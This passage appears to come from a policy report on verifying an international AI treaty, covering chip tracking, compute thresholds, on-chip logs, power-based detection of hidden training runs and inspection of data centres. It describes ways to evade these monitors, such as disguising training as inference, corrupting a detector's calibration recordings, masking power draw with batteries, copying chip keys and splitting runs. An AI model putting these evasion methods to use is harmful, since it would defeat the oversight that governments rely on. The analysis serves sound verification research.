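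CSET compared five kinds of check on exported chips: visits, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and electronic location methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only visits and delay-based checks, an electronic location method, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. Feldgoise still recommends visits as a supplement because delay-based checks have serious limitations.

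Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to CSET, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough for export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in. A treaty that requires chips to stay in monitored buildings would need greater precision, since a chip could move to an unmonitored building across town without any clear change in the signal delay.

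Security is a bigger obstacle. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can put a copy in a small device near the server, and the device will answer for the chip while it works elsewhere. A smuggler may lack the skill to do this, but a government with the chip in its own laboratory has time, money and experts. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against such a government, and estimate that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop.

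A faster option is to add a secure processor beside each existing chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Development would take an estimated one to two years, and production and installation another year. Inspectors would need access to every chip once, and each side would need to be confident that the other had not built in a back door.

### Products and laws in late 2026

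Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, generally available since May 2026, already reads data from customers' servers and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works with Nvidia's three latest generations of chips and can cryptographically confirm that hardware from the two newest is genuine.

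On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. It gave no starting date and did not explain how audits would establish a chip's location. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, well under 1 per cent of the world's stock.

A proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, would go further. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Either delay-based checks or "periodic" audits would satisfy the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that operators can prepare for audits they can predict, and argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice.

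The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

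A treaty would need the same mechanism on chips and servers in both the United States and China, with neither country controlling it alone. Neither Nvidia's software nor the bill would be enough. The bill covers only chips sent abroad, so China would learn nothing about chips in the United States. Nvidia's software reports to an American company, whose word China has no reason to accept.

### Chips or buildings

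Since chips need power and cooling, the parties to a treaty could instead look for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to put chips first.

Their main reason is that a developer may be able to spread a training run over many sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 per cent, they argue, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use, which is probably too little to reveal the site.

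A rule on data centres would also cover much that the treaty doesn't aim to limit. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use in 2024, so inspectors would have to visit many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. They would be looking for AI chips anyway, and those come from a small number of plants, whereas a state can put a data centre almost anywhere.

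These arguments are strongest for chips that inspectors have tracked since manufacture and weaker for chips that have already disappeared, because finding a missing chip means finding the building it is in. Scher and Thiergart accept that lost chips will be hard to find and recommend monitoring data centres as well.

### What a count leaves out

As with centrifuges, a correct inventory of chips does not show how they are being used. Someone other than their owner may even be using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent most of their computing power. Epoch AI counts those chips under the cloud companies that own them, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic.

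Knowing where a chip is reveals little about what it is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A treaty would still need to track chips, although the article treats this uncertainty as a reason not to, because inspectors cannot check what a chip is computing until they know that it exists and can reach it. Counting chips shows only who has the capacity to break the rule, so a separate check on the computations is needed to show that nobody has done so.

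### Cutting off supply

Suppliers can punish a violation by refusing to sell more chips, but the chips a state already has will keep working. Unlike a power reactor, which stops when its fuel runs out, a chip needs only electricity and occasional repairs. Suppose an embargo prevents a state with 100,000 H100s from replacing the 5 per cent that fail each year. After a year, it would still have 95,000. In the first 90 days, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost as much as without the embargo.

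Scher and Thiergart report that newly made chips take more than a year to become most of the world's computing stock, so a state under a chip embargo would fall behind others over years. That prospect may deter a government that wants to stay competitive, but an embargo cannot stop a training run that finishes in three months.

Withholding chipmaking equipment and maintenance takes effect even later, because a factory has to run short of working machines before it makes fewer chips, and the shortage reaches data centres after that. The Match Act, another of the bills attached to the American defence package, would tighten limits on equipment sales to China by ASML and others. According to Eastland, an earlier version would have banned these firms from servicing some machines already there, but the current one lets them do so with American permission. Restrictions also cost suppliers money,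 and ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Repeated use can weaken this kind of leverage. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. One member who voted for the measure writes in the Townhall column that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He expects the same to happen with chips. The satellite rules were unilateral, though, and a state might have less reason to build its own supply chain if a treaty guaranteed it chips while it complied.

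Chips that needed a regularly renewed licence to operate would give other states faster leverage. Scher and Thiergart mention designs in which an international regulator issues the licence. If each licence lasted 30 days, the regulator could stop a 90-day training run partway through by refusing to renew the licences, without knowing where the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten list one proposal that works through firmware, the software built into a chip, so some chips already in use might not need new hardware. A government could still try to defeat the mechanism in its own laboratories. It would also have to give an outside body the power to switch off computers that its economy and armed forces rely on.

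## Training compute as the object

Anyone deciding whether to withhold a licence or cut the power to a group of chips needs to know what those chips are computing. A treaty can address this directly by governing the training run, meaning all the computation used to set one model's weights. Its rules apply once the run's total passes a compute threshold.

Inspectors who arrive after a violation can still find the chips, but they can no longer observe the training run. Once a run ends, the chips go back to other work and look the same as before. The only remaining evidence is a set of files, an electricity bill and whatever records the operator kept. Inspectors therefore have to observe a run while it happens, or make the operator keep records that nobody can forge afterwards.

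### How much computation a run takes

The total follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100 per cent because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

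| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A lower threshold covers more models but gives inspectors less time to catch a violation. A state with 100,000 H100s under inspection could finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP between weekly visits.

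The total can also be worked out from the model's design. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the prediction takes about two operations per weight, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would complete in about 18 days. If the records show the same chips busy for 60 days, the operator has to explain what they were doing for the other 42 or so.

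One possible explanation is low utilisation, which an outsider would find hard to disprove. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days and reports 25 per cent utilisation when the true figure is 40 per cent. The difference is about 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a second large model.

### The case for a compute threshold

Governments have already written training-compute thresholds into domestic rules. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

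Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, gives six reasons for using this measure:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
2. Compute is a single number that developers can calculate cheaply.
3. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold usually gets a weaker model.
4. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, so precautions can begin in time.
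5. Outsiders, such as cloud companies, could check the total without seeing the model or its data.
6. Cost rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Heim wants the compute threshold to trigger closer examination of a model, and other evidence to determine which rules then apply. Flagging a harmless model this way does little harm, because evaluators only lose some time. A treaty that bans training runs above a threshold has no second stage, so it would block harmless models above the threshold and permit dangerous ones just below it.

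The weakest part of the case is the link between compute and danger, which Heim calls perhaps the most controversial. Better training methods, post-training, and the extra computation a finished model can use when it answers all weaken this link.

Better methods matter most over several years. If they make training g times as efficient each year, then after t years a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to

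10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

to cover the same capability. Scher and Thiergart's figure for g is about three. The value depends on what an estimate includes, and would be higher if it also counted gains from better data and post-training. The table shows what several rates would do in four years.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP after four years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 10²⁴ | about 6 years |
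| 6 times | about 8 × 10²² | about 5 months |
| 16 times | about 1.5 × 10²¹ | about 3 days |
| 60 times | about 8 × 10¹⁸ | about 20 minutes |

The last row is better read as a reason to doubt that such a rate could last than as a forecast. But even at a factor of six a year, an unchanged threshold would soon miss the models that worried negotiators. Lowering it to match would bring in runs that a university could afford, and the treaty would lose the narrow scope that makes a threshold attractive.

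Heim does not think it obvious that thresholds must fall over time. If the purpose is to watch the most capable models of the day, a fixed threshold may be enough, since the developers of those models also tend to use the most compute. He also objects to a clause in the EU law that lets officials revise the threshold as hardware becomes more efficient, because cheaper hardware lets more people afford a given training run but does not change the model it produces.

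Post-training weakens the claim that less compute means a weaker model. A developer might use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to teach the model to break into computers. The second stage may account for most of the danger, but it adds little to the total, which stays below 10²⁶ FLOP.

A finished model can also do better on a hard problem if it reasons at greater length or makes many attempts. This takes more computation when the model is used but leaves the weights unchanged, so a limit on training compute does not cover it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as these gains grow, the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. A limit on a state's total computing power would still restrain the gains, because they require chips every time someone uses the model.

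### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that operators described their declared work accurately, and that no other large-scale work took place, whether in known data centres or on hidden chips. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and describes six layers of checks.

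| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity. | Both sides must trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing. |
| Network taps | A device copies the data that chips exchange and compares it with the declared work. | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power or other physical signals, and trusted chips re-run part of the declared work. | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust. |
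| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence. | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are. |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. | Some people lie well. |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted messages. | Other countries cannot easily check the findings. |

According to Baker and colleagues, a complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, and several together would cover one another's gaps. The layers also fail for different reasons, so a whistleblower could still expose a state that forged its chip logs. But only the three layers that rely on people are close to ready, and a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers make much more progress. The open problems in 2025 included designing suitable network taps and proving from the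 data they copy that a cluster ran only its declared work.

### Checking a declared run

The most detailed scheme for on-chip records comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It assumes a developer that will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. The check proceeds as follows:

1. **Snapshots.** Firmware on each chip occasionally saves the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. It logs a hash of them, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the weights.
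2. **Transcript.** The developer stores the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from various points in the run.
3. **Sampling.** Inspectors collect the logs from a random sample of chips.
4. **Matching.** For every snapshot in those logs, the developer provides a hashed transcript of the run that supposedly produced it.
5. **Re-running.** The two sides jointly repeat parts of the training and check that the result matches the snapshot.

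A snapshot that matches no valid transcript reveals an undeclared run. Inspectors can also use the transcript to check rules about more than size, such as a limit a treaty could set on how much reinforcement learning a developer uses to teach a model to write code.

Large training runs are easy to detect by sampling chips because they leave snapshots on many of them. Suppose a state has 100,000 monitored chips, and every chip used in a hidden run holds at least one snapshot from it. Under the formula used for nuclear inspections, inspectors would need to sample about 23 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run on 10,000 chips. For the same chance, they would need to sample about 230 chips if the run used 1,000, and about 13,400 if it used 16.

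The scheme depends on firmware that a government's own engineers cannot alter. It also needs a full count of chips, since an operator could otherwise keep those used for a prohibited training run out of the sample. Shavit concedes that many older chips lack the necessary security features, and that because of these and other unmonitored machines, the scheme cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size.

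Checking a training run by repeating it is difficult. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that an inspector has no single correct result to compare with, because two runs conducted honestly from different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models. Short stretches are more predictable if the developer has committed to a starting point and to the order of the data. Repeating a few training steps will then give the same result except for small rounding differences.

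Those differences arise because chip models round and add numbers differently. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same calculation gives 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Over a long training run, such discrepancies can accumulate and produce different weights.

Developers can remove the differences. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose whole pre-training run anyone can check. Its developers published the data and saved the weights every 100 steps, and an auditor can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. However, the core calculations ran several times slower than with standard software. A state is unlikely to accept that slowdown for its most valuable models, so inspectors would probably have to tolerate small mismatches and decide which ones are signs of cheating. A cheat would try to keep its deviations within that tolerance,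 and Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as another open problem.

### Accounting for the rest of the machine

A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. A power meter can help detect undeclared work, because every operation uses energy and an operator cannot forge readings from a meter that inspectors control.

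Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. On an A100, an operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers in the calculation. An operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply, let inspectors assume that it was expensive, and spend the saved energy on something else. For these measurements, the most that the meter could miss is

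the smaller of (2.14 × h + 0.26) and 2 × (1 − h)

where h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up, and the answer is in the same unit. The terms have these meanings:

- 2.14 × h is the energy the operator can save on declared work, divided by the cost of the cheapest hidden operation (0.51 picojoules).
- 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the machine uses when idle.
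- 2 × (1 − h) is the machine time left over, doubled because the chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42. A meter alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of everything the machine could have done at 16 bits. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the figure falls to 66 per cent. Both figures are worst cases that assume the operator has every advantage at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid 41 per cent.

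Further restrictions, including letting inspectors re-run the declared work under the same conditions, cut the worst case to 5.9 per cent. If that held for 10,000 H100s over 90 days, the hidden work could still reach about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This kind of accounting could support a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at such a site, but not a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors can also look at the pattern of a chip's activity. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, and each update of the weights often shows as a brief dip in power use.

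Four experiments from 2026 tested whether a monitor could recognise these patterns when the operator tried to disguise them.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect hidden training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the detector. In the last round, the evader had a copy of an earlier detector and paused training whenever that copy began to detect it.

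In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe around a chip's power cables, where the operator's software could not alter the reading. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The most effective way to disguise training was to train only a small add-on to the model and scatter the updates among long stretches of inference.

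Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures the power use of a whole site rather than of individual chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The paper's program tracks that rhythm even as it drifts.

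| Experiment | Hardware | Training detected | False alarms and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% overall accuracy; 43–87% for the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 3.06% false positives; useless if the operator can fake the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% overall accuracy; 48–88% for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule | Only four disguises |
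| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second samples | One false alarm in 8.8 hours; one very small model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs; at least 87% of the best-disguised within a day | 1% false alarms per five-minute sample; no test at a real site |

These results are encouraging evidence that training leaves a recognisable pattern, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could rely on that pattern against a government. The real measurements come from one to eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. Larger runs may be easier to detect, since Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips. But their method needs readings that the operator cannot falsify, and Kimpson and colleagues note that the protected hardware and software for this do not exist yet.

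Even small error rates would produce many false alarms at a large site. With 3.06 per cent false positives, a site with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would have about 300 flagged chips at any time. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the same site would have more than 1,100 an hour. Kimpson recorded that rate on a chip that was idle for most of the test. Inspectors could ignore isolated flags, because a large run occupies many chips at once. But that works only if the errors are independent, and new permitted software might cause false flags on every chip that runs it.

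An operator could also sabotage the monitor while its alarm level is being set. Kimpson found that mixing 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set that level was enough to make the monitor miss the best-hidden run completely. The monitor still raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

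The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a 90-day run would take about 290 days. Kimpson and colleagues found that the best disguise against the site meter needed 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model, though they measured this only on a tiny model. A battery between the chips and the meter might hide the rhythm of the chips' power use without slowing the run, and inspectors would then need a meter between the chips and the battery.

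A site that is allowed to do some training is even harder to police. The rhythm of a small, permitted run can trigger the same alarm as a prohibited one, and the run's size can't be determined from that rhythm.

### Runs that are hard to count

A developer can stay below a threshold by dividing its work. If it splits one run among several cloud companies, each sees only part of the total, so the companies have to recognise training on their own machines and pool their records to detect the full run. Ten separate runs of 10²⁵ FLOP do not produce the equivalent of one 10²⁶ FLOP model, but a developer can use hundreds of small runs to find a better training method and then train a dangerous model below the limit. It can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. A cap on each developer's total training compute per year would catch more of this, but it would also restrict ordinary research.

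Reinforcement learning makes it unclear what counts as training compute, because the model's attempts at tasks are inference and can use much of a run's compute. A run that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 90 per cent of it on attempts, exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the attempts count, since the rest of the run uses 2 × 10²⁴. A treaty should count the attempts, because the model learns from them.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish these attempts from ordinary service to customers. A developer can run the attempts and the updates on different chips, so many of the chips would run only inference. In the closest tests, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training by diluting it with up to 20 times as much inference or by updating a model while it was in use. Their detector caught about half of these cases at first, and 87 to 100 per cent after it was trained on other disguises. Those tests ran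 training and inference on the same chips, so they provide little evidence about detecting a developer that separates them.

Developers also continue training from older models. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later adds two runs of 3 × 10²⁵. No single run reaches 10²⁶, but the final model has received 1.2 × 10²⁶. The EU law's threshold covers this case because it counts a model's cumulative training compute, but that total is harder to verify when the original run took place before the treaty, on chips that kept no logs. States could register hashes of their existing models when they join, so that inspectors would know which model each later run started from. Inspectors would still have to rely on the developer's own figure for the compute already used on those models, and a state could start from a model it had left off the register.

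### What outsiders know about current models

Negotiators would also struggle to say which existing models a threshold covers. Researchers used to publish how much compute they used to train their models, but Heim noted in 2024 that this was becoming less common, probably for competitive reasons. The figures for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were already estimates made by outsiders.

For a closed model of 2026, an outsider has to guess most of the quantities in the formula. Suppose the evidence points to between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, a run of 60 to 120 days, and utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent. The total could then be anywhere from 8 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the outsider could not tell whether the run crossed a 10²⁶ threshold. Lists of chip owners do not narrow this range much, because they do not show who rents the chips or how many of them worked on one training run. A treaty would have to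 begin with confidential declarations from developers, and inspectors could check declarations about past runs only where records survive.

### Stopping a run

A training run cannot be confiscated, so other states can stop it only before it ends and only through something it depends on, such as the chips, the electricity or the company that rents out the machines.

Suppose a meter detects a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP after one day and other states need 60 days to respond. The run would be about a fifth complete when they acted if it used 10,000 H100s, but would have finished a month earlier if it used 100,000. Only a response that needs no further negotiation, such as operating licences that lapse within days, would be fast enough against a state with 100,000 H100s.

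## Data centres as the object

Cutting the power to a data centre also stops a training run, without any change to the chips. A treaty could therefore govern the site by requiring states to declare their AI data centres and let inspectors visit them.

### Which buildings count

Epoch AI, which keeps a public catalogue of the largest sites, defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings (usually less than 10 kilometres apart) that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. A treaty would need a firmer definition, because two buildings 12 kilometres apart can train one model if a fast cable connects them.

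The definition also has to leave out data centres that only do other work, such as storing files and hosting websites. Scher and Thiergart expect these to make up most of the sites that a general rule on data centres would cover.

A data centre is easier to recognise from outside than the kind of chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A large data centre without AI chips can have all three. Epoch AI often has to infer the kind of chips from what the owner has been buying. Confirming it under a treaty would require delivery records or a visit.

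### Why negotiators might choose buildings

A frontier data centre cannot be moved, and building one takes months or years. During that time, satellite images can show the land being cleared, the roofs going on and the cooling equipment arriving. The largest site in the catalogue by power, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego. Epoch AI puts the cost of such sites at about $38 billion per gigawatt.

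Outsiders can also estimate a site's capacity from photographs, since nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building listed almost the same capacity. Where Epoch AI had another estimate of IT power, its model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure.

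A rival can work out the most a site could compute from its IT power. If each H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and networking, a 100-megawatt site could run about 67,000 H100s and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks.

Power is a rough measure, though. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has less power than New Carlisle (946 megawatts) but more computing capacity: 1.1 million H100-equivalents against about 820,000. A limit in megawatts also loosens as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure of about 1.6 times a year for the improvement in chips' energy efficiency. If that continued, a 10-megawatt building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 65,000 in four years. A treaty should therefore set the legal limit in computing capacity and use power only to decide which buildings to look at.

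### Inspecting a declared site

No treaty has yet used a full inspection system for data centres. One based on the main proposals could work like this:

1. **Declaration.** Each state lists its AI data centres, with their locations, owners, power supply, and the number and type of chips. Other states compare the list with satellite images, building permits and chip sales.
2. **Baseline visit.** Inspectors check the floor plan, count the racks, test a random sample of chips, and record where power and data cables enter the building.
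3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on equipment, and cameras watch the chips and the exits between visits.
4. **Routine inspection.** Inspectors return to test a new sample, check the seals and account for chips that the operator has added or replaced. They also collect the records needed to check what the chips computed.
5. **Challenge inspection.** A state with evidence of a violation demands access at short notice, including to undeclared places. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.
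6. **Verified switch-off.** If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the operator turns them off and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include challenge inspections. Only one, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would also gather chips into a limited number of monitored sites. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely, and inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit.

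The number of data centres that inspectors would have to check depends largely on the size limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The upper figure is close to the number of nuclear facilities the IAEA already inspects. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000.

### Commercial and military secrets

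A declaration would reveal little new about the location or power supply of a large American site, because photographs and public permits already show both. Visiting inspectors would learn more, including which chips the operator uses, how it connects and cools them, and how much capacity stands idle. They might also learn who rents the machines, which Epoch AI says is often secret. Cameras that record deliveries could give a competitor early warning of an upgrade.

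Baker and colleagues propose limiting checks to large-scale computing and thoroughly vetting any monitoring device before it enters a building. The vetting matters because a device that can report a violation might also be able to leak a model.

Classified government sites are the hardest case because governments would resist opening them to inspection, but exempting them would give a state an obvious place for a forbidden training run.

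Inspectors could rule out some of these buildings from outside if their power and cooling were clearly too small to reach the treaty's limit. For a larger building said to have no AI chips, they could monitor the gate, as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and check deliveries for chips. This would work only if the building had no AI chips when monitoring began, so someone the other side trusts would have to look inside once at the start.

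No such solution exists for a classified site that does contain thousands of AI chips. Like Saddam Hussein's palaces, it would be a plausible hiding place that its owner also had good reason to close to foreigners. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, which is easier to avoid before armed forces come to depend on such sites.

### Looking for undeclared sites

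Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders could find data centres of four sizes. The table gives their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large site with extensive cooling | Good |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size | Fairly good |
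| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centres. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Millions of commercial customers each use about as much electricity as a site with 100 H100-equivalents. Foreign inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records.

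Data centres are harder to detect when a state tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They concede that this part of their analysis is very uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies may have methods unknown to the public.

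The 10-megawatt threshold is based mainly on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Such small samples leave a lot of room for error. A program that finds 20 large sites out of 20 could still be missing about one in seven, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it also wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million commercial buildings would give inspectors 1,000 false alarms to check.

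Epoch AI's catalogue is broader evidence of what outsiders can find. In November 2025 it covered 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten use this share. By September 2026 the catalogue covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79.

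A group of researchers used commercial satellite images and public documents to locate perhaps half of the world's AI computing capacity. They can also assess sites in China, and estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2.

But these figures do not measure how well anyone can find a hidden site. Epoch AI often starts from company announcements, news reports and permits, which a secret site would not have. It also says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Looking for cooling equipment can fail too, since Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling equipment and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

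### Data centres under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the seabed as a place to hide a training run. Companies already run computers there in sealed capsules cooled by the surrounding water. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

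Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found that it could supply the necessary 150 to 200 megawatts by cable and that cooling would be easy. The site would need about 75 to 100 capsules, each using much more power than the 0.24 megawatts used by Microsoft's underwater capsule.

Maintenance would be the main obstacle to running a data centre underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Engineers fix many such faults by hand, for example by cleaning or reconnecting a cable. An underwater site would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship.

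An underwater data centre would be easiest to detect during construction. It would need a pressure hull similar to a submarine's, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships.

Once the site was running, its heat would rarely be noticeable at the surface. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick it up, often inside the host's territorial waters, and its sound could be mistaken for that of other electrical equipment. These are rough calculations rather than measurements at sea. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide a data centre on land, where maintenance is easier.

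Their findings on construction also apply on land. Inspectors would be more likely to find a large site if monitoring began before it was built, so they would benefit from satellite images taken before the treaty was signed.

### One training run in many buildings

Limiting the size of data centres would restrict large training runs only if those runs need large data centres. Ordinary runs usually do, because their chips exchange results at every step over very fast links. In distributed training, however, groups of chips in different places can work separately for many steps and then exchange a compressed summary of what changed in the model.

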